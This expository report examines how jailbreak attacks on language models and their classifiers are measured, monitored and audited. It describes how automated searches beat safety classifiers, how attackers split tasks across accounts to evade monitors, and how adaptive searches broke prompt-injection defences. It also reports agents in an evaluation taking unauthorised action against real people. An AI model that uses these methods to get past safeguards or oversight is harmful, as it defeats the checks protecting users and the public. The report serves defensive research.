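UK AISI then showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack can succeed with only one bit of information per query, namely whether the input was blocked. The attack worked against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and against the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5. In both cases, the resulting jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that had not been used in the search. UK AISI scored each answer by the technical details it contained.

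| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best of 50 tries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| The same, with basic improvements to the prompt | – | – | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

Without the attack, the average score against Constitutional Classifiers was 0%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack's result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against the classifiers.

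These prices make the attack look easier than it was, because they leave out months of research and development. Even with UK AISI's help, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it. The attack also works only against the classifier. To get past the model's own refusals, UK AISI used a basic jailbreak that a person had found, though it says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop.

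The main qualification is that the accounts UK AISI used were exempt from bans. The institute expects that repeated flags would have closed a standard account. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on filters and model together, using a pipeline they had built themselves. They report a success rate of 71% with black-box access and 33% by transfer.

UK AISI gave its results to both companies before publication, and both have since developed specific countermeasures. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough, because the attack is a general search procedure that could be rerun on the improved ones. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the conference paper on the same work, notes that the search triggers relatively many flags and recommends monitoring many interactions together.

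### Money, time and accounts

The 660,000 queries cost $330, or 50 cents per thousand. A tenfold price increase would bring the bill to only $3,300, which would hardly deter a serious attacker but would drive away many honest customers. A rate limit of 60 queries a minute would do a little more, because it would stretch the search to about seven and a half days, inconveniencing the attacker and giving the vendor time to notice.

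Account restrictions are a better barrier. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* that researchers should compare attacks by the number of calls to the target, because quotas, abuse detection and suspensions make these calls scarce. The number of calls allowed can change which attack is better. On the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

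If an attack needs Q queries, a share f of them sets off the filter, and the vendor closes an account after k flags, the attacker needs about

fQ / k

accounts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one query in ten is flagged. A search of 660,000 queries then produces 66,000 flags. With a limit of 100 flags, the attacker needs 660 accounts, and with a limit of 10 he needs 6,600. If each new account costs him $5 in phone numbers, payment cards and trouble, the accounts cost $3,300 in the first case and $33,000 in the second, many times the price of the queries.

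OpenAI may warn users who try to get round its safety filters, according to its page *Why did I receive a warning about my account*. It may also disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop the person from opening new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety*. Neither page gives figures for how often these measures work.

A vendor can't simply ban people at the first flag. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, and one request in 100,000 is a real attack. Out of a million requests, the filter would flag about 500 harmless ones and at most 10 attacks, so about 98% of the flagged requests would be harmless. OpenAI warns Astra's users that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to computer security.

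Repeated flags are much better evidence of an attack than a single flag. At 0.05%, an average customer sets off the filter once in 2,000 requests, while the attacker in the illustration does so once in ten. Some honest people, such as chemistry teachers, will set it off more often than average, but they are very unlikely to do so thousands of times. An attacker who runs the whole search from one account is therefore easy to spot. If the attacker spreads the search over thousands of accounts, each account may have no more flags than an unlucky customer's, and the vendor has to find out which accounts belong together.

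### Monitoring one user's queries

Two studies led by Davis Brown of the University of Pennsylvania have measured how well monitoring across queries works. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) examines attackers who split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and have a weaker, unguarded model combine the answers. When asked 50 multiple-choice biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The best version of the splitting attack got 50.6% right, using at most twelve calls to GPT-5 per question.

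A monitor that reads one prompt at a time is unlikely to detect a harmful request split into several questions. One measure of detection is the AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open-weight safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.71 on ordinary jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the split-up questions. Training on examples of both raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

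The researchers then judged users instead of individual prompts. An attacker can evade a monitor that checks only recent queries by asking enough harmless questions to push the suspicious ones out of view, so their monitor keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history and has a language model read them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller Llama-Guard. Diluting the attack with harmless questions still caused many more false alarms. The method also relies on the vendor being able to trace all of a person's queries to one identity, which an attacker with many accounts tries to prevent.

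### Monitoring across accounts

The second study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), drops that assumption. In its attack, one model divides a hacking task among several AI agents, each in its own account and unaware of the overall goal. At modest false alarm rates, a standard monitor caught only 20% of these attacks, although it caught nearly all attacks that split a task within a single conversation.

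Their own monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into an embedding and assigns it to a cluster of similar conversations, whichever accounts they came from.
3. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious members.
4. When a cluster has collected enough evidence, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to block the request.

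Only the last step takes much computation, and about 99% of requests pass with almost no extra delay. The researchers mixed the attacks with ordinary traffic in two proportions. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
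| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Pooling evidence across accounts helps, but these results still fall far short of what a large service needs. The false alarm rate of 1.47% is nearly 30 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, though the first is measured over conversations and the second over requests. At that rate, a service would block 14,700 conversations in every million. A real service probably also has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew.

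An automated search for a jailbreak should be easier to catch than these attacks, because it sends huge numbers of similar texts, which stay similar when the attacker changes accounts. A two-month trial provides some evidence for this. Six testers, who could see the monitor's scores and clusters, made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names, and they kept reusing variants of the same attack after switching names. The monitor had been designed for divided hacking tasks, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, and flagged them more often as related attempts built up in other sessions.

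Brown and colleagues found that changing file names and vocabulary could scatter an attack over several clusters and delay its detection. The final version of their monitor therefore compares each request with several related clusters. They concede that an attacker who works very hard to disguise an attack can still complete part of a task. Neither study tested its monitor on UK AISI's attack, so the reasons to think a monitor would catch that kind of search are its conspicuous traffic and the results from other attacks.

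This kind of monitoring can also detect an attack too late. Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, against about thirty targets by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks. The company uncovered the operation after it was under way, by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

Account bans are most useful while an attacker is still searching for a jailbreak, because the search takes many queries. A finished universal jailbreak needs only a query or so per question, and someone who gets it from a friend can use it from a new account that has never set off a filter. Bans also don't hinder the search for transferred suffixes, which runs on other models. Against these attacks, the vendor has to rely on a filter that reads the request or on recognising a jailbreak it has seen before.

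## Measuring robustness from outside

A successful attack proves that a model can fail. A failed attack proves only that one method, on one day, didn't find a failure. Write A for the set of all attacks open to an outsider and S(a) for the success rate of an attack a. The model's vulnerability is then

V = the largest S(a) for any a in A.

A model's vulnerability is the success rate of the strongest possible attack. A tester can try only a few of the possible attacks, so every measured success rate is a lower bound on vulnerability. If all the attacks tried fail, the lower bound is zero, which is true of any model.

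Even for image classifiers, where the attacker may change each pixel only slightly, computing V exactly is usually infeasible. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) explain in *RobustBlack* that researchers instead use the best attack they have, which gives a bound only as tight as the attack is strong. In their tests, low success rates seem to have had two different causes. LGV, a strong transfer attack, succeeded 87.39% of the time on ordinary classifiers but only 2.17% against a 2020 defence that trains the classifier on adversarial images. Much of that drop was probably real robustness, since such classifiers also resist attackers who have the weights. Another attack, BASES, succeeded only 1.26% of the time against the most robust classifiers, but 12.55% when the attacker also used robust classifiers as surrogates. The targets were the same, so the lower rate was due to the choice of surrogates.

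### Gradient masking

Researchers who work on images found that some defences stopped the usual attacks without making the classifier more robust. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest ten before the picture reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it fails. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker can look for them by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or by using a search that needs no gradient.

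This effect is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for it in nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within the limits each paper had set on the attacker, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely, reducing the classifier's accuracy to about 0%, and the other partially.

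When a vendor withholds a model's weights, outsiders cannot compute its gradients. This is a useful obstacle to attackers, but it also means that an outside attack may fail for lack of gradients rather than because training made the model robust. For language models, even a failed attack that uses the weights proves little about robustness. GCG, which uses gradients, succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama-3-8B, and a random search without gradients later succeeded on more than 90%.

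### Twelve defences and attackers who adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences for language models, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and some put a filter around the model. Two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed list of old attacks or a general method such as GCG that nobody had adjusted to the defence.

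The researchers adjusted theirs. Their main attack on AI assistants is an evolutionary search:

1. Take a few earlier attempts from a database, with their scores and the target's responses.
2. Have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write eight new attempts based on them.
3. Send these to the defended system, and have another model grade the results from 1 to 10.
4. Store the best attempts of each kind, so that the search doesn't settle on one idea, and repeat for up to 800 queries.

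For other defences, the researchers trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning and gave it the part of the paper that explained how the defence worked.

The table compares the search with a fixed attack from AgentDojo, a standard test of assistants that use tools. Each cell gives the success rate of the fixed attack, then that of the search, on 80 cases.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
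|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% |

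Against GPT-5 Mini without any defence, the fixed attack had a 0% success rate, while the search succeeded in three-quarters of the cases, with a median of 58 queries per success. A customer who ran only the fixed attack might have concluded that the model needed no protection.

The defences outside this table did no better. Trained attackers succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, two training methods, and in 98% of cases against RPO, a protective prompt. Against MetaSecAlign, another training method, the search raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%.

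Attacks on the defence MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarise in the second run, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same actions. On the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B, a search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know this. Once the attacker knew, the search soon found texts that gave their instruction only in the first run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

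The researchers conclude that defences based on prompts add no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 cases, the drop is more than sampling error, although the researchers report that the search varies a lot from run to run and they ran it once per case. They expect more runs to break GPT-5 Mini in most cases too. Their attackers also had help that a customer of a commercial product may lack, such as a filter's confidence score.

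People needed less help than the automated search. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the assistant act on their text but didn't know which defence, if any, was in place. The contest and the search shared 29 combinations of task, model and defence. Between them, the participants broke all 29, while the search broke 69%, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

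The paper concludes that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Such a failure is stronger evidence of robustness the harder the evaluators tried, but readers can't judge that effort from a success rate alone.

### What a success rate counts

In most papers, the attack success rate is the share of requests that the attacker got answered, and not the share of attempts that worked. For n requests it is

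ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ J(rᵢₖ),

where rᵢₖ is the k-th reply obtained for request i, and J is 1 if the judge counts the reply as a success and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that one success among all the tries is enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare this with medical trials. Nobody would judge a new drug by how many patients survive two years and the old one by how many survive three, but comparisons of jailbreaks regularly contain mismatches of this kind.

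One paper reported an 89% success rate for its own attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat and 31% for GCG, an existing attack. The new attack kept the request the same and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It generated eight replies at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising of the 392. GCG got only one reply per request. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%, so the new attack could have scored higher without being any better per try.

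Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how the settings affected the success rate. With one reply per request, the rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all of them. With 49 replies per request, it rose as the replies became more random. To see how both can be true, suppose two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is then 20% however often the attacker tries. If instead each of the ten succeeds one time in five, the rate for a single try is also 20%, but after 50 tries it is practically 100%. More randomness moved the model towards the second case.

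Any attack that uses many tries should beat the baseline of repeating the plain request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, sampling 50 highly random replies to each of 160 unaltered requests succeeded at least once for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same measure with about 50 tries, though with a different judge.

Many of those 160 requests aren't harmful. One asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the set on a single try with no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests on political activities against OpenAI's rules and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence about safety, so a report should always include the rate for the same requests without an attack.

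In the contest described above, participants broke all 29 combinations at least once, but the share of submissions that worked ranged from nearly 0% to 44%. With GPT-5 Mini and Prompt Sandwiching, only two or three submissions in a thousand worked. Some defences even seem to do harm when judged by this rate. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. The increase probably reflects who entered which challenge and how often they submitted shorter versions of a text that already worked, which the prizes rewarded.

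### The figures of 2023 again

The table of transfer results in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* combines success rates counted in different ways. The combined row allows four prompts per request, and the PaLM-2 column allows several replies to each prompt, so neither is comparable with the rest. Zou and colleagues also noticed that PaLM-2's default randomness produced more harmful replies and kept it, but they removed randomness for the GPT and Claude models.

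Counting an attack as successful when any of several replies complies could easily reverse a ranking. The suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded on 36.1% of requests to PaLM-2 and 29.1% of requests to GPT-4, which makes PaLM-2 look weaker. If, for illustration, the researchers checked four PaLM-2 replies to each prompt and all requests were equally hard, a success rate of 10.6% per reply would produce the 36.1%, because 1 − (1 − 0.106)⁴ ≈ 0.361. A proper correction requires knowing how many replies there were and how many of them complied.

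A small test in the same paper shows that its figures are lower bounds. One of the researchers took the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and spent a short, fixed time rewording each by hand. Simple changes were often enough to make the attack succeed.

When a tester has kept all the replies, there is a fair way to convert results to a common number of tries. If k of m replies to a request were successes, the chance that n replies drawn at random from them include at least one success is

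1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n),

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from m. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) uses this formula and gives nearly every attack in its comparison the same budget of 512 replies per request. With 5 successes among 512 replies, the formula gives about 1% for one try, 40% for 50 tries and 100% for all 512. Any of these could appear in a paper as "the success rate" for that request.

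### How much a run of failures proves

If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If an attack succeeds on 1% of tries, the chance of seeing no success in 300 tries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who has failed 300 times can therefore rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, but not a rate slightly below 1%. In general, after n tries without a success, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n at the same confidence level.

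Small test sets leave much more uncertainty about an attack's success rate. An attack that fails on all 50 requests in a set could still have a true success rate of nearly 6%.

These bounds apply only to further attempts of the same kind. In tests on GPT-5 by Lian and colleagues, the rewriting attack TAP succeeded 0% of the time, while their own attack succeeded 18.67% of the time. All the success rates are multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 tests, so the bound for TAP would be about 1%. Using that as a bound for all attacks on GPT-5 would understate the success rate of the second attack by a factor of almost twenty.

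An adaptive attacker violates the assumption of independence by using each reply to choose the next attempt. The chance of success can therefore rise during the search, and the attacker may be learning during a long run of failures. UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. The first 10,000 blocked queries of such a search would have given an upper bound of 0.03% on the success rate, but that bound would not apply to attempts made after the attacker found a universal jailbreak.

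Repeated queries may not be independent tries. If the model gives 300 identical refusals to the same text, or the vendor treats the account more strictly after the tenth query, the tester has made far fewer than 300 useful tries.

### Errors of the judge

The language models that judge replies can miss real successes and raise false alarms. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate for one reply per request is

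TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

If a judge has a false positive rate of 5%, a model that never complies will still appear to comply 5% of the time. The judge's error also differs between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, when two judges often mistook one of its harmless ways of responding for compliance.

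A judge's false alarms matter most for attacks that make many tries, such as Best-of-N. With 10,000 tries per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would flag at least one reply to almost every request, even if the model never produced a harmful one.

Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that earlier methods of judging jailbreaks greatly overstated their success compared with human opinion. One reason is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. The model agrees to help but produces something useless, and a judge that looks for refusals counts this as a success. The paper's judge measures how much useful information the reply contains.

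*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human-labelled replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, including plain requests. The labellers saw only replies that the StrongREJECT judge had already marked as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the two percentages, but it also says that the lowest harm ratings were the most common, which fits these counts. On that reading, people agreed with the judge on only about 22% of these replies.

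Four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced selection of the same replies. One was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain requests and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. Combining judges didn't help much, because they often made the same mistakes.

The comparison with a coin flip applies only to replies that looked harmful to another judge, a limit the paper's title omits. The selection had removed obvious refusals, which make up most replies in a test and which any judge gets right. Among the remaining replies, the judges couldn't separate real successes from false alarms. Those replies decide the success rate, especially for attacks that stop at the first reply the judge flags. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks and the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

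Their correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. This is reasonable when each request has one flagged reply, but when there are several, the chance that at least one is real is higher. If precision is 30% and the errors are independent, one flagged reply gives a 30% chance and five give 83%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request. It also offers a set of 41 requests for which replies are easier to judge, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Testing with this set gives more reliable results but covers a narrower range of harms.

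A human study in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* found that automated judges overstated attack success rates by up to 213%. At that extreme, a true rate of 10% would be measured as 31%. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model used and the wording of its instructions, so two papers that both used a language model as judge may not have used comparable judges.

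Judge errors are a bigger problem when an attack uses the judge's score during its search, because the search can raise the score without producing a successful attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker model meant to make the target print a certain phrase got a high score by repeating the phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their reported attacks by hand.

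Even with careful human labelling, measured success rates depend on what counts as harm. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers looked for willingness to comply, so they counted instructions as harmful even if those instructions would fail in practice. Under a stricter standard, the true success rates would be even lower.

### What makes closed systems harder to test

Anyone who doubts a result on an open-weight model can download the same weights and repeat the test. The tested version of a closed product may no longer exist, and a silent update can even change the system partway through a long test. Some vendors offer dated versions, and Zou and colleagues named the ones they used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But a dated version fixes only the model at best, and the filters around it may still change. Testers can at least check for changes during a test by sending the same small set of requests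 at the beginning and end and looking for a difference larger than chance would produce.

Vendors also retire old versions altogether. The original replies are then the only evidence left, and if the researchers didn't keep them, nobody can correct the reported success rate later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that the published code often doesn't include the calculation. The logged data weren't detailed enough to recompute old results in a comparable way, so they ran new experiments, which they could do because their examples used Llama 2, an open-weight model.

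Randomness in a model's replies adds noise to test results, and the tester may not be able to turn it off. Turning it off can also hide failures. If a model complies with a request one time in ten, a test that always takes the most likely reply will record a refusal every time, even though ordinary customers will sometimes get the answer.

Hidden filters can also distort the count. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 end in a written refusal, 30 in a reply that begins to comply and then stops, and 10 in a full answer. The system's failure rate is 10%, but the model's may be as high as 40%, because a filter may have stopped the 30 partial replies. This matters to anyone who uses the same model through an interface without that filter. A tester who records all 90 incomplete results as refusals will miss the difference, and may also count error messages from an overloaded server as refusals.

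Vendors may also suspend a tester's account. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives this as a reason for leaving closed models out of its study. It reports that sending harmful text for judgement often led to suspensions, and that interrupted tests could bias the results. The unsent requests are unlikely to be a random sample, since suspensions probably happen during the most aggressive attacks.

Researchers have reasons to keep testing old open-weight models, which are cheap to run, don't change, and allow comparison with earlier results. Lian and colleagues, for example, tested their 2026 attack on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but also on Vicuna and Llama 2, which date from 2023. Their headline figure is an average success rate of 99.71% on 26 open-weight models, compared with 18.67% on GPT-5. Both figures may be right, but readers can learn almost nothing about the newest commercial models from an average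 over many models that were already easy to break.

AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, makes defences in image research easier to compare by giving them the same minimum test. Language models have no accepted equivalent, so researchers still have to describe their tests in each paper.

### What a report should state

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a success rate measured on a closed system:

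- **The system.** The product, the interface, the model version, the dates of the test, the settings, any known filters, and whether the account had special permissions.
- **The requests.** How many there were, where they came from, which of them the attacker used while building the attack, and how often the plain requests succeeded.
- **The attack.** What the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback he received, and how many variants of the attack he tried on the target before choosing the one in the report.
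- **The budget.** The number of queries per request, including those spent on failures, and the number of accounts.
- **The count.** Whether one success among several tries was enough, the success rate for a single try, and the result of simply repeating the plain request equally often.
- **The judge.** The definition of success, the exact judge and its instructions, and its error rates against human labels, separately for each model and each attack.
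- **The other outcomes.** Written refusals, fixed filter messages, replies cut short, technical errors and requests never sent, each counted separately.
- **The uncertainty.** The raw numbers behind every percentage, and for a result of zero, the highest rate that the number of tries leaves possible.
- **The cost to honest users.** How often the system refused or botched harmless tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Protect AI filter cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%, and a system that does nothing would resist every attack.
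- **The records.** Whether the researchers have kept every reply, so that others can apply a different judge or a different count after the vendor has retired the model.

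## Whether outside testing is enough

Even a tester who follows all of this advice sees only what the vendor's interface returns. Some researchers therefore want outsiders to have access to the internals of closed models, while developers worry about losing control of their models. Governments became involved in the dispute in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to withdraw a new model over a single reported bypass.

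### The case for looking inside

An audit is a structured check of whether a system, and the way its developer built it, meets stated requirements. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors can't audit a system properly if they can only send inputs and read outputs. As far as the researchers knew, every outside audit of a leading commercial model had worked this way.

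Their complaint goes beyond weak attacks. An auditor can't try every possible input, so he has to guess which ones matter. He may miss, for example, a backdoor, which is a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. He also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without removing the underlying fault. When the auditor finds a failure, the outputs don't show its cause, so the developer may just train the model on the failed examples and leave the cause in place.

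An auditor with the weights could use gradients to look for attacks, and could also attack the model's internal numbers directly instead of going through text. Write h(x) for the internal state that a text x produces, F(h) for the probability of a harmful reply from state h, and H for a set of states that includes every state a text can produce. Then

max F(h(x)) over all texts x ≤ max F(h) over all h in H.

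Outside testing can only give a lower bound on the worst failure that text can cause. An auditor who could show that even direct changes to the model's internal states cause only small failures would know that no text can break the model. In practice nobody can search all of those states, and some of the failures among them will come from states that no text produces. Casper and colleagues still expect attacks on internal states to support stronger assurances, though the evidence they cite comes from image models.

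By fine-tuning the model, the auditor could learn what it can do without its refusals, since training on a few harmful examples can remove nearly all of them. Studying the model's internal state could also give evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor with only outside access who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics can only compare many replies to conservative and liberal users. With inside access, he can check whether a classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If it can't, the model is unlikely to be adapting to them. Casper and colleagues admit that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet used them to analyze a large model thoroughly.

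For language models, the need for gradients is probably the weakest part of this case. Without gradients, attacks on one small open-weight model needed perhaps 50% more queries, and several attacks that use only the model's text output work very well. Casper and colleagues count human-written attacks among the most effective, but they argue that gradient methods find a different kind of failure, such as those triggered by gibberish suffixes that no person would think of. Their points about fine-tuning and about separating the filter from the model don't depend on gradients being useful for attacks.

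### Between an ordinary account and the weights

Developers don't have to choose between an ordinary account and handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | How the developer can limit leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Nothing special needed |
| Grey-box | Also read some internal information, such as token probabilities | Return only selected numbers |
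| De facto white-box | Run gradient attacks, fine-tuning and other analyses on the developer's servers, without copying the weights | A special research interface |
| White-box | Everything, including copying the weights | A secure room on the developer's premises |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests | Confidentiality agreements |

The last kind can accompany any of the others. An auditor who knows what the developer has already tested can focus on what it hasn't, and one who has the training data can trace a fault to its source.

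De facto white-box access is difficult to arrange because an interface can leak weights without displaying them. If it returns the product w · h of a weight w and the activation h it multiplies, an auditor who also knows h can divide by h to get w. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure by which a developer can object to a particular request and have someone rule on it. Under another proposal, auditors would write their tests on a complete mock version of the model and its data, and the developer would run the finished tests on the real one.

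On-site inspection has precedents in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors see confidential records under contracts and laws that punish leaks and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors might even be less likely than employees to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

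### The developers' case

The strongest reason for caution about widening access to the weights is theft, because every additional person or interface with access gives a thief another way in. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning and run it without filters, rate limits or account bans, and the developer can't take the copy back. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes access controls, limits on data leaving its systems, monitoring and a programme against insider threats, all intended to protect the weights.

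Casper and colleagues think developers could reduce the risk from audits to about the level of existing practices. But they say that designing a secure and flexible research interface is still an open problem, and they are unsure whether companies could enforce rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on employees without outside legal structures. The security objection is therefore serious for access to the weights, but much weaker for access to token probabilities or a filter's decisions, which don't let anyone run the model elsewhere.

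Outside testing can be dangerous even if the developer keeps the weights. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident, and announced changes to its test security. A developer can reasonably ask how well an outside laboratory will contain a powerful model before giving the laboratory a version with fewer safeguards.

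Developers can also argue that a test should resemble a real attack. Customers can't see gradients or classifier scores, so they might never find a failure that a tester found by using them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) supports part of this argument. It points out that black-box audits reflect how the system would behave in use and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. However, it calls black-box access the necessary minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more.

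The argument from realism has two weaknesses. A jailbreak found with special access can still work from an ordinary account, because using it requires only the finished text. Attackers can also keep trying for as long as the product is on sale, while testers may have only a few weeks. Extra information can make up for the missing time, as it did in the image attacks of Ilyas and colleagues. Testing with fuller access is therefore a better guide to what a patient attacker could eventually find, although testing through the product better indicates how much work that would take.

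Developers also have less respectable reasons for refusing access. Casper and colleagues mention that an audit may reveal poor performance, known vulnerabilities or careless management, and expose the company to legal claims. They quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They also worry that a weak audit can persuade regulators that a system needs no further scrutiny.

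### Who gets more than the public

UK AISI has the longest public record of testing safeguards by arrangement with developers. It has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, extended its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and added one with Microsoft in May 2026. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of its testing team, said the team had jailbroken every model it had tried.

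The time needed to jailbreak a model varied widely. One model took about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. On a single model, a jailbreak for forbidden biology questions took about five hours, and one for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. Davies attributes the longer times to targeted investment by the companies, because more capable models were only slightly more robust. He calls the time to a jailbreak a rough measure. It also depends on the attackers, since a team that has spent two years on jailbreaks will probably need less time than a beginner.

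In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Anthropic has promised government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, along with computing power and help from its staff.

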